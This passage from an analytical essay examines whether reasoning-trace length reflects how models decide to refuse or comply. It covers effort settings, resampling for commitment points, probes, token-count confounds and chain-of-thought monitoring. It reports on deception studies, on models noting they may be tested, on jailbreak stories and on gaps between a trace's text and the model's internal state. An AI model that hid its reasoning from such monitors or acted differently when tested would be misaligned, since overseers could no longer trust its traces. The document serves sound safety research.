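The conclusion about fluency depends on whether high effort made the models reason more. In a small follow-up that saved visible reasoning traces, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a trace for most of its answers, but Claude Sonnet 5 produced one for only 3 of its 24 high-effort answers. If Sonnet 5 wrote as few traces in the main experiment, its shift away from the text probably came from something else that the effort setting changes, or from chance.

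Experiments on people have the same problem when participants ignore a time limit. In both cases, the remedy is a manipulation check, which here means measuring how much each setting changed the reasoning length. Hu and Wang did this for GPT-OSS by dividing the average trace length at high effort by the average at low effort. The effort setting hardly changed the length of arithmetic traces. It had more effect on logic and relational problems, but the effect was still modest compared with the differences between tasks.

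Hu and Wang mainly tested whether raising the effort setting makes trace lengths match human response times more closely, and found that the match hardly changed. They acknowledge that this would tell us little if the setting had failed to change the length, and that their statistical tests were inconclusive. Vankov and colleagues found that effort hardly changed accuracy on most tasks. Without a check on length, a result like this could mean either that extra reasoning is useless or that the models did little extra reasoning.

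Hu and Wang suggest that the effort setting works as a ceiling, limiting how much a model can write but not making it write more. A model that needs 100 tokens for a sum will use about 100 under any higher ceiling. If they are right, raising the effort should barely lengthen easy refusals, such as the 60-token Wi-Fi trace, and would mostly lengthen traces on requests that already drew long ones. An average over all requests could then hide an effect on the difficult requests.

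On harder questions, the effort setting does change how long the same models reason. Carlon and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-OSS runs on the same science or general knowledge question, one at low or medium effort and one at high. In 14% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model, the test and the settings, the lower-effort run had finished by 512 tokens while the high-effort run was still going.

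Stating a token limit in the prompt worked much less well. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and to stay within a limit, which they varied from 512 to 16,384 tokens. This instruction shortened traces by 12–17% compared with leaving it out, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the median trace had about 3,700 tokens under the tightest limit and 3,900 under the loosest. Each doubling of the limit lengthened traces by about 1%.

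A check that only counts how many traces stayed within the limit could miss that the limits barely changed their length. At the loosest limit, 99.2% of the traces were within bounds, but at the tightest, only 1.9% were. The model wrote about the same amount each time, and the loosest limit was longer than almost anything it would have written anyway. Researchers should therefore check whether length changed between conditions. They should also keep the runs that exceeded the limit, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem of the ten-second experiments.

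A prompt can also change a decision without changing the length. In another experiment, Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. When told to reflect, Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning set to "none", relied more on the text and less on the purpose, although it had no extra time or tokens. People made the same shift after a real delay. So if a decision changes when a prompt asks for long reflection, the request itself, rather than any additional reasoning, may have caused the change.

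### A shorter trace or an earlier stop

A setting that changes the length of the reasoning may also change how the model reasons. At low effort, a model might reason as it does at high effort but stop sooner, or it might take a different approach from the first sentence. Final accuracy and total length are not enough to tell which happened.

Carlon and colleagues compared lower-effort and high-effort runs at the same reasoning length. If a low-effort run finished after 400 tokens and the high-effort run on the same question went on to 2,000, for example, they cut the high-effort trace at 400 tokens, forced an answer from both and compared the answers. In GPT-OSS, answers from the completed lower-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than answers from the high-effort reasoning cut at the same length.

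Most of lower effort's lead seems to come from having finished. When the researchers stopped every run at 512 tokens, pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added between 3.4 and 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs in which neither run had finished added between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of those differences was clearly different from zero. High effort could still give more accurate answers when the researchers let it finish. So lower effort made GPT-OSS commit to an answer sooner but didn't clearly improve its reasoning up to that point.

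The traces differed in style from the start, however. A classifier could identify the effort setting from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy, and lower-effort traces contained fewer mentions of alternative strategies. Instructing Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and have a usable answer early raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points. A gain of 2.7 points remained in pairs where neither run had finished, so this instruction apparently changed the reasoning and not just the stopping point.

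These tests involved no safety decisions, as Carlon and colleagues point out, but the method would also apply to them. Suppose a model refuses 85% of harmful requests at low effort and 95% at high effort. A researcher could cut each high-effort trace at the length of the low-effort trace for the same request, then make the model decide at that point. If the model still refused 95% of the time, the improvement would not have needed the later text, and high effort must have changed how the model approached the request. If it refused only 85% of the time, the improvement would depend on the text after the cut.

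The forced decisions would need a separate check. Carlon and colleagues found that forced answers from completed traces matched the model's natural answers at least 98% of the time, but an unfinished trace has no natural answer to compare with. A model interrupted partway through its reasoning might refuse because that reasoning had already led to refusal, or because it refuses by default when it has to answer early.

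## Experiments that find where in the trace the decision is made

Resampling can narrow down where in a trace a model decides to refuse or comply. Researchers cut the trace after its first sentence, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it refuses. Then they do the same after the second sentence, the third, and so on.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a trace has five sentences and the researchers generate 10 endings from each cut:

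| Text the model keeps | Refusals out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 5 | 0.50 |
| Request and sentence 1 | 6 | 0.49 |
| Request and sentences 1–2 | 10 | 0 |
| Request and sentences 1–3 | 10 | 0 |
| Request and sentences 1–4 | 10 | 0 |

The model could still have complied until it wrote the second sentence, and afterwards it always refused. That sentence is the trace's commitment point, the place after which the final decision hardly ever changes. Later sentences may explain the refusal or plan its wording, but they don't affect whether the model refuses.

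The estimate is rough with only 10 endings per cut. A model that would refuse three times in four still refuses all 10 times in about 6% of such samples. More endings would make the estimate more precise, but 10 per cut already requires 500 endings for a single trace of 50 sentences.

### How much depends on the trace

Before looking for the commitment point, Yamaguchi and colleagues checked whether the trace affects refusals at all. They took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five existing test sets and added 500 more borderline prompts for this check, because some models refused so many of the originals. Each of four models wrote five traces per prompt and five answers from each trace, giving up to 25 compliance scores per prompt.

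| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation for a prompt | Standard deviation once the trace is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once GPT-OSS-20B had written its trace, its decision was practically certain. The two R1-Distill models still had about half of their variation at that point. Some of that variation was in how detailed the harmful answers were, but these models probably also wrote some traces after which they could still either refuse or comply.

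Small samples can produce part of the fall. If a model complied with a prompt 10% of the time regardless of the trace, five answers would contain no compliance in 59% of cases, and the average standard deviation would drop by roughly a third. The 38% fall in Qwen3-8B would therefore be weak evidence by itself.

Individual prompts provide much stronger evidence. Every model refused some prompts about half the time overall, but on those prompts all the answers from any one trace had nearly identical scores. If the trace made no difference on a 50–50 prompt, the five answers from one trace would all agree by chance one time in 16, and this would happen for all five traces on about one prompt in a million. So on at least some prompts, what the model writes in its trace determines whether it refuses.

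### Early and gradual commitment

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 such prompts for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B and resampled 10 endings after every sentence. In the Llama model, the variation fell sharply near the beginning of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell more gradually over the whole trace.

The researchers suggest that training may explain the contrast. The Llama model learned by copying R1's traces, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with rewards and taught it to reason about safety policies. A copied trace might look like deliberation without influencing the decision in the same way. But the models also differ in size, so comparing these two can't show whether training is the cause. The researchers also chose only prompts on which the trace decides the outcome, so the results show when the decision is made on such prompts but don't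 measure how common those prompts are.

One experiment tested the opening sentence directly by giving the Llama model different openings for the same prompt and having it complete each one 15 times. One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When the trace began by saying that "someone is asking me" how to do this, the model refused every time. When it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the average compliance score was 0.98. The same two openings gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same teacher.

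In the published examples, which cover six prompts, all nine openings that described a person asking for something led to scores of 0.07 or less in the Llama model. Openings in which the model took on the task as its own mostly led to compliance, though less reliably.

None of these sentences contains an argument for or against helping. The model's internal state at the end of the prompt is the same in every attempt because no tokens have been sampled yet, so the difference in outcome must come from the words it happened to start with. The trace therefore influences the decision, but this doesn't mean the model reached the decision by deliberating.

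Dishonest decisions can follow a longer build-up. *The Point of No Return* (2026) measures, sentence by sentence, how often a model goes on to deceive. In one example, from a task called Bluff, the model reasons about tactics and trade-offs until one sentence turns them into a concrete plan to deceive, and the deception rate jumps at that sentence.

### Predicting the decision from the first token

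Researchers can also look for early decisions with a probe. A language model internally represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict, for example, whether the model will eventually refuse. Researchers train the probe on many cases with known outcomes, then test it on cases it has not seen.

Ri and colleagues trained probes on the model's state at the first token of the trace to predict whether it would refuse or comply. Across four models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Predictions from the text of the first token alone were near chance, so the signal isn't in the word itself. The signal is weak through most of the prompt and rises sharply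 near the end.

A model's decision can be predictable before the model has made it. Someone who read only the requests could probably guess many of the decisions, because some requests are plainly harmful. Ri and colleagues compared their probe with the first token's text but not with a classifier that reads the request, so their result doesn't show how much of the signal reflects a decision and how much reflects recognition of the kind of request.

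They also looked at how quickly the outcome settles. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from every cut. Their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of refusals among the eight answers. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and coin flips would average 0.875. At the 20% cut it was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it kept falling.

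A low average can include many undecided cases. If 77% of the cut traces were completely settled and the other 23% were equally likely to end in compliance or refusal, the measure would be 0.2. Agreement at one cut also doesn't guarantee the same decision at the next. A model that always complied when stopped at 20% and always refused at the end would score 0 at both points.

Most of the models complied somewhat more often as they kept more of their traces, so later text changed some decisions. Ri and colleagues also sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority decision stayed the same on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. The changes did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three models became more compliant, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more.

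### Stopping the model or letting it continue

Researchers who cut a trace can either make the model answer immediately, as Yuan and colleagues did in their honesty experiments, or let it continue reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) treats the results of the two methods as separate quantities that have to agree only when the trace ends.

An invented case shows how resampling and forced answers can give very different results. Someone writes a harmful request in a simple cipher. The model always spends its first 200 tokens decoding the message, and then always refuses. If researchers cut the trace at any point and resample the rest, the model still refuses every time, so the decision seems fixed before the trace begins. But if they force an answer after 50 tokens, the model has not yet decoded the message and agrees to help. Forced answers would change to refusals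 at around token 200, so the decision would seem to be made there.

The refusal was certain in advance, but it also depended on the reasoning. Resampling alone would miss this dependence because it detects the trace's influence only when different attempts can end differently. That is a good reason to pair resampling with a test that removes or interrupts the reasoning.

### Changes of direction that change nothing

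Some traces look deliberative because they argue first for one decision and then for the other. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings affect the decision. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing. For each swing, the researchers generated 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it.

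About 74% of the swings happened when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of answers went the same way. Most swings (71% to 92%, depending on the model) had no statistically significant effect on the decision. When a swing did affect the decision, it nearly always moved it in the direction of the text.

Visible swings are also a poor guide to how often reasoning matters. Per 1,000 traces, Qwen3-8B had about 1,200 swings, of which 100 significantly changed the odds of refusal. GPT-OSS-20B had 320, of which 90 did. A reader would think Qwen3-8B deliberated far more, although the two models had about the same number of swings that significantly changed the odds.

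The test may undercount somewhat. If 97% of answers are already refusals, another argument for refusing can raise that share by at most three points, which would be hard to detect with 100 answers. Such an argument might still keep the model from drifting back. But this limit would not explain why many swings toward the opposite decision left a locked outcome unchanged.

### Fixed outcomes and open ones

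Ri and colleagues' results suggest that the decision is mostly made before the reasoning starts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found requests for which the reasoning entirely determines the decision. Both findings can be true of the same model because they describe different requests.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts. It always refuses 450 of them and always complies with another 450. For each of the remaining 100, it has a 50% chance of refusing, depending on what it writes in its trace. The best possible predictor at the first token would get all 900 fixed cases right and, on average, half of the others, for an accuracy of 95%. Its AUROC would be 0.995, higher than any of the figures that Ri and colleagues emphasize, even though it would do no better than chance on the 100 prompts where reasoning matters.

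No probe at the first token could do better on those 100. If two attempts at the same prompt start with the same token, the model's internal state at that token is identical, so the probe must make the same prediction for both, even when one ends in refusal and the other in compliance.

The standard deviations in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how common open cases are. A prompt whose outcome is a coin flip has a standard deviation of 0.5. If all the variation came from such prompts, they would make up about 9% of the prompts for GPT-OSS-20B, 21% for Qwen3-8B and 42% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The variation is probably spread over more prompts, with less in each. The test sets also contain many borderline requests, so ordinary use would presumably produce fewer open cases.

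A model may also reverse its decision at the very end of the trace. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that in poorly aligned models a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, while well-aligned models showed little or no drop. In a poorly aligned model of this kind, even a long trace with strong internal signs of refusal through most of it would not guarantee a safe answer.

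### Easy questions and hard ones

Researchers at Goodfire and Harvard found a similar split between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B multiple-choice questions and tried to predict each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways: using a probe, forcing an early answer, and having another language model read the text.

On general knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's final choice accurately almost from the start, well before the reader could. One of R1's traces went through all four options three times, while the probe put more than 90% probability on the same answer throughout. On GPQA-Diamond's difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as R1 reasoned. The contrast was less clear in GPT-OSS-120B, which had a noticeable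 gap between its text and its internal state even on hard questions.

Refusing an obviously harmful request probably resembles recall, while the disguised request in the cipher example requires several steps. If the parallel holds, reasoning should matter most on requests that are hardest to classify. Nobody seems to have tested this by sorting safety prompts by difficulty and locating the commitment point in each group.

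The researchers also say that backtracking and sudden realizations occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but their figures show a weaker pattern. In R1's answers to the general knowledge questions, such moments made up 2.0% of the steps when the probe was confident from beginning to end and 4.5% of the steps in other traces. The ratio is 2.25, so a "wait" in the trace is only weak evidence of real uncertainty, about as weak as the evidence that activity in Broca's area gives about language.

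Stopping early measures how much of the reasoning text was unnecessary. Ending R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the general knowledge questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Tokens before and after the commitment point

These experiments suggest dividing a trace's length into the tokens before the commitment point and the tokens after it. Only those before it could have been used to reach the decision. The Wi-Fi traces, with invented commitment points and a third trace for comparison, might divide like this:

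| Trace | Tokens before commitment | Tokens after commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's request | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Second person's request | 40 | 1,460 | 1,500 |
| A harder request | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model's reasoning was longest for the second person's request, but it used the fewest tokens there before committing to a decision. Before committing on the harder request, it used about 20 times as many tokens as on either of the others.

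How well total length reflects the part before commitment depends on how much each part varies. If the two parts vary independently, the correlation between the part before commitment and the total is

SD(before) / √(SD(before)² + SD(after)²),

where SD is the standard deviation. If the part before varies by 50 tokens and the part after by 500, the correlation is 0.10, and length is almost useless as a sign of how long the decision took. With the two figures swapped, it is above 0.99.

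But the lengths of the trace before and after commitment may be related. If every decision fell exactly 20% of the way through, the total would always be five times the part before commitment, so total length would measure that part perfectly. Ri and colleagues' finding that most outcomes settle within the first fifth of the trace therefore doesn't by itself make length uninformative. To check, researchers would need to report commitment points in tokens as well as percentages. For requests whose outcome never varies, resampling puts the commitment point before the first token, so there is nothing in the trace for length to measure, except in cases like the cipher.

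*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point at which three models committed to an answer on mathematics, logic and science problems. In most traces, the model went from no clear answer to its final one in a single sentence, and a significant portion of the text came after that. The position of this sentence varied greatly between model families, so traces of equal length from two models could have very different amounts of text before and after commitment.

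Definitions of commitment vary too. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it at the first step where a forced answer is correct. If a trace has T steps and this happens at step c, the share written afterwards is

(T − c) / (T − 1).

For a 50-step trace with the first correct answer at step 10, this is 40/49, or 82%. With only two options, though, a model that is still guessing would be right at the first step half the time, and this definition would count it as committed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the earliest point after which the preferred action never changes again, which better suits a choice between refusing and complying. *Drop the Act* also cautions that such a measure concerns timing, not whether the reasoning caused the answer.

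Readers often cannot find the point in a trace where the decision is made. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* examined 1,276 decisions, with a typical trace of 1,480 tokens, and could identify a commitment in the text of only 753. In the other 41%, no sentence marked where to divide the tokens into those before and after the commitment.

### Alternatives to counting tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* measures effort by how late predictions settle in a model's layers. It calls a token deep-thinking if the model's provisional prediction for it gets close to the final one only in about the last 15% of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. Predictions for words such as "and" usually settle early, while predictions for the result after an equals sign tend to settle late.

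Across 32 combinations of model and test, the share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, against −0.59 for the token count. Most of that improvement comes from the change of sign, because predicting higher accuracy for shorter answers would already give a correlation of 0.59. The measure failed for some combinations, with a correlation of −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one mathematics test. All of these correlations come from averages over five groups of answers, and grouping can make correlations much stronger, as it did in Davidson's data.

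The measure is also difficult to apply to safety decisions because it doesn't show what the effort was for. A model that has already decided to comply may work hard on a calculation in its draft, and those tokens would count as deep thinking. The tests covered only mathematics and science.

Another approach treats the model's internal state as a path from token to token. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measured how direct this path is by dividing the straight-line distance between its ends by the distance traveled. After adjusting for length, the paper found that harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Without the adjustment, harder problems appeared to have less direct paths, because they produce longer ones and directness falls with length for purely mechanical reasons. In a random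 walk, it falls roughly as 1/√n, from about 0.10 after 100 steps to 0.02 after 2,500.

So a measure designed to replace length can end up measuring length anyway. The adjusted measure clearly distinguished reasoning models from ordinary chat models only in programming, and it hasn't been linked to when a model makes a decision. Resampling and forced answers are still more direct tests of a safety decision, though they take more compute.

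### Whether longer traces are easier to monitor

A trace can be useful even if most of it comes after the decision. Companies use monitors, usually other language models, to read traces for signs of misbehavior such as deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the study *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and in almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

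This is consistent with early commitment. A monitor only needs the text to reveal what the model is doing, and a plan or draft that the model writes after deciding can do that very well. In the Wi-Fi example, the 1,460 tokens after commitment would help a monitor predict the refusal even though they contribute nothing to it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise separates whether a person can follow a trace from whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

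The advantage of longer traces has limits. In one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), OpenAI found very low monitorability. Model size also matters, because a larger model does more computation per token and may need to write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort can roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but this takes more compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

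OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This made monitoring more successful, particularly when the original reasoning effort was low. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new trace. These results are preliminary, and a model could invent an explanation after the fact. Still, they suggest that a short trace can leave out information about the model's behavior that more reasoning would reveal, even after the answer.

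## Other causes of long and short traces, and how to test for them

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 harmful prompts. The harm is clear in 800 of them, and the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each. The other 200 prompts are ambiguous, and the model writes 900 tokens for each.

| Prompts | Trace length | Refusals | Compliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear-cut | 200 tokens | 760 | 40 |
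| 200 ambiguous | 900 tokens | 80 | 120 |

The 160 unsafe compliances have an average trace of (40 × 200 + 120 × 900) / 160 = 725 tokens, and the 840 refusals average (760 × 200 + 80 × 900) / 840 = 267. The average is almost three times as high for compliances because three quarters of them come from ambiguous prompts, compared with fewer than a tenth of refusals. Within each kind of prompt, trace length is the same whether the model complies or refuses, so the gap doesn't show that the model talked itself into complying.

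Now suppose that whenever the model complies, it also drafts its answer inside the trace, which adds 500 tokens. Refusals still average 267 tokens, but compliances average 1,225, so the gap grows from 458 tokens to 958. Separating the two kinds of prompt no longer removes the gap, because compliances are 500 tokens longer on both clear-cut prompts (700 against 200) and ambiguous ones (1,400 against 900), even though the model used none of those extra tokens to decide whether to comply.

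The same two causes can also offset each other. Suppose that in a mirror-image set of harmless prompts, the model complies with 760 of 800 clear-cut ones and 80 of 200 ambiguous ones, with the same trace lengths and 500-token drafts as before. Compliances average 767 tokens and over-refusals 725. Ambiguity lengthens the refusals by about as much as drafting lengthens the compliances, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that length has nothing to do with the decision.

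### Differences between requests

Some prompts draw longer traces than others, and whichever decision is more common on those prompts will look like the product of long reasoning. Models usually err more on hard prompts, which also tend to draw longer traces, so this bias mostly makes errors look slow. It can be large, and it seems to have caused most of the raw difference in length between failed and successful traces in Wang's visual puzzles.

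Adjusting for a difficulty score is riskier than comparing attempts at the same prompt, because length does not always rise with difficulty. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that models reason more as problems get more complex, but less on the hardest ones, even when they have tokens left. A short trace might therefore come from a request that is very easy for the model or from one that is beyond it, and a linear regression would treat the two alike.

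Longer prompts may also lengthen traces. This matters for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse), many of which wrap a short harmful request in a long story. If a jailbreak works and the trace is long, the story may have caused both, in which case the length is weak evidence of how hard the model weighed the request. One test is to put a harmless request inside the same story. If the trace is just as long, the story accounts for the length.

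The amount of thinking per request also tends to fall as a conversation gets longer, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers. When Claude works as an agent, calling tools and reading their results, most of the reasoning typically comes right after a new user message, and later steps may have none. Someone who builds up to a harmful request over 20 messages would probably get a shorter trace than someone who asks in the first message, even if the two requests were equally hard for the model.

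A short trace late in a conversation may also draw on a long one from earlier. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made it the default to keep available reasoning from previous turns in the model's context. Most of Anthropic's recent models also keep earlier reasoning in context. To compare such traces fairly, a researcher can place the request at the same point in every conversation, or add up the reasoning tokens over the whole conversation.

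### Text in the trace that isn't weighing the request

There is little direct evidence on how much drafting lengthens the traces of compliant answers. Failure First, a project that tests models against jailbreaks, found that compliant answers were longer than refusals, but the reasoning before them was about the same length (1,129 tokens for compliant answers and 1,110 for refusals). The comparison covered only 137 answers from several models and did not hold the prompt constant, so drafting could still lengthen traces a great deal in some models.

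When the trace is hidden, a researcher can't measure only the part before the draft begins, but changing the length of the requested answer gives a rough check. If asking for one paragraph instead of three pages shortens the traces before compliance but not those before refusal, drafting probably caused part of the difference in length between them. The researcher also needs to check whether the refusal rate changes, since the model may treat a request for one paragraph as less harmful.

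Repetition can add much more text than drafting. Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a correct mathematical trace the model could do without. They cut each trace after each step in turn, forced the model to answer at every cut, and found the earliest cut that gave the right answer. Across four models and two sets of problems, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that point. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough to get the right answer for at least half of the correct traces.

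These figures probably overstate the waste. The earliest cut is after step one, so the method cannot distinguish a model that needed its first step from one that could have answered without it. A lucky guess at an early cut also counts, even if the model would have answered differently at the next cut. The result also depends on which model finishes the problem. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from the same partial traces, the unneeded share fell to between 31% and 60%. Even so, the shares are high enough that a difference of a few hundred tokens between two traces could easily be unneeded text.

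In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) studied what that text consists of by having a classifier label each step of a trace by its role, using 13 categories. In correct traces, the model could give the right answer after about a third of the steps on average. Before that point, more of the steps restated the problem or recalled definitions, and after it, more of them checked work or drew conclusions. Stopping models when this balance shifted saved 20% to 50% of the tokens on standard tests with similar accuracy, although harder tests required more caution.

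Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for refusals and compliances. It would show whether a model that reasons at length before an unsafe answer is weighing the request more or only checking a recipe more. Labels would not catch a model that repeats itself, since each repetition can look like a new argument. Running the trace through a file compressor would roughly measure the repetition, because a paragraph repeated ten times takes up little more space when compressed than a single copy does.

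A model may also write about whether it is being tested. If it refuses more often when it does this, its refusals will have longer traces for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the request. Suppose a model mentions testing in 30% of its traces on harmful prompts, adding 200 tokens to each, and refuses in 95% of those cases and 70% of the others. About 37% of its refusals would then mention testing, compared with 7% of its compliances. This would make refusals about 60 tokens longer on average, and a researcher might mistakenly conclude that longer reasoning made the model safer.

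Researchers can test whether a prompt's resemblance to a benchmark affects the results by writing each prompt in two versions, one that looks like a benchmark question and one that looks like an ordinary message, and assigning them at random. If the benchmark version produces both more refusals and longer traces, some of the link between length and safety comes from that resemblance. This method is better than discarding the traces that mention testing, which would remove mostly refusals.

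### What the reported token counts include

As of fall 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report reasoning tokens, and all three count the reasoning the model generated, not the summary.

| Company | Where the count appears | Relation to the output count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `thinking_tokens`, under `output_tokens_details` | Included in it |
| OpenAI | Under `output_tokens_details` | Included in it |
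| Google | `thoughtsTokenCount` | Separate from it |

The last column is easy to get wrong. In an example from Anthropic, a response has 348 output tokens, including 312 thinking tokens, which leaves about 36 for the rest of the output. A program written for Google's models would add 312 to 348 and report 660.

Researchers should use these fields rather than estimate the trace's length from the visible text. Subtracting the visible answer from the total can overstate it, because OpenAI's models also generate formatting tokens that developers don't see. A few extra tokens hardly affect the count for a 1,500-token trace but would noticeably change it for a 60-token one.

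Some settings change what the reported reasoning length measures. In OpenAI's pro mode, the total covers all the work the model did to produce an answer, so it may not be the length of one continuous trace. Some newer Claude models write progress updates for the user between tool calls, and these arrive in the same kind of block as reasoning. Adding up those blocks to measure an agent's deliberation would include messages such as a note that it has found a bug and is about to fix it.

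A count of zero can be correct, since no effort setting guarantees that Claude will think, but it can also be an error. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Batch Prediction*, describes results from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that left out the thinking count even though the model had thought. In *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a user of Groq, which hosts other developers' models, describes responses that contained reasoning text but had a reasoning count of zero. Each is a single complaint, and the companies may have fixed the problems since, but software that reads a missing count as zero would make such an error look like evidence of impulsiveness. Rounding is easier to spot because the counts will all be multiples of the same number. If a provider rounded to the nearest 64, a 60-token trace and a 90-token trace would both appear as 64.

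The number of tokens in a text can also depend on the model, its encoding and the language, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. Suppose a paragraph of reasoning takes 300 tokens in English and 450 in another language, and a model reasons in whichever of the two the user writes in. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests in the other language, it would seem to comply after longer reasoning, even if the traces were translations of each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing traces only within one model and one language. With open models, they can also run all the text through a single tokenizer, which corrects for differences between models but not between languages.

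Truncation is the most serious of these causes, because it can change how safe a model appears as well as how long its traces are. Developers set a single limit for the reasoning and the answer together. If one of OpenAI's models reaches the limit while still reasoning, the developer gets an incomplete response with no visible answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

If the researcher in the worked example with drafting limits each trace to 1,000 tokens, the limit cuts off all 120 compliances on ambiguous prompts, which would have needed 1,400 tokens. If the researcher then discards the incomplete responses, 40 compliances remain out of 880 responses, and the rate of unsafe compliance falls from 16% to 4.5%. The average trace for a compliance falls from 1,225 tokens to 700. The model would look both safer and quicker to comply than it is. This data supports only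 the conclusion that the model complied with between 4% and 16% of the prompts, because each incomplete response could have ended in compliance or refusal.

The bias gets worse in experiments on reasoning effort. Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to reach the token limit at high effort and above, so discarding incomplete responses removes more from the high-effort group. If compliant responses need more tokens than refusals, high effort will seem to make the model refuse more.

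### Training for length

The length of a model's traces depends heavily on what its developers rewarded. Zhai and colleagues argue that if reinforcement learning rewards right answers and ignores length, nothing in training pushes the model to stop reasoning. They prove that no finite average stopping time is optimal under such a reward.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of a right answer after T tokens is 1 − 0.5 × exp(−T/500), which starts at 50% and rises toward 100%. Each extra token helps a little and has no penalty, so the best length is infinite. Zhai and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty of λ for each token. With λ = 0.0001, the best length in this example is about 1,150 tokens, and the model is right 95% of the time. With λ = 0.00001, the best length is about 2,300 tokens, and the model is right 99.5% of the time. The developer's choice of λ has doubled the length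 of every trace, on easy and hard problems alike.

Real models do stop, so the theorem describes a pressure on them and doesn't predict how long their traces will be. The example also assumes that more reasoning always helps a little. Gema, Hägele and colleagues found tasks where it hurt, and on those tasks a model could get more reward by stopping, even without a penalty. Still, comparing the trace lengths of two models from different developers may reveal more about their rewards than about how carefully either one treats a harmful request.

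GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, can create a more specific bias. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

With two right answers (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. The original version of GRPO weights each token by the answer's score, Aᵢ, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. Among right answers, short ones are reinforced more per token than long ones.

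Over many rounds, dividing by the length of the answer favors short right answers and long wrong ones. If a developer scores safety decisions this way, both unsafe compliances and over-refusals would tend to have longer traces than correct decisions, regardless of the request's difficulty. Dividing by a constant instead removes this bias. Comparing attempts at the same prompt doesn't, because the bias occurs within each prompt. A clean test is to train two copies of a model, one with each kind of division, and compare their errors. Outsiders can at least check which kind the developer of an open model used.

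Trace length also depends on the stage of training. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes a common pattern in which traces shorten and then lengthen during reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints of the same model could produce traces of different lengths for that reason alone, even if safety training took place between them.

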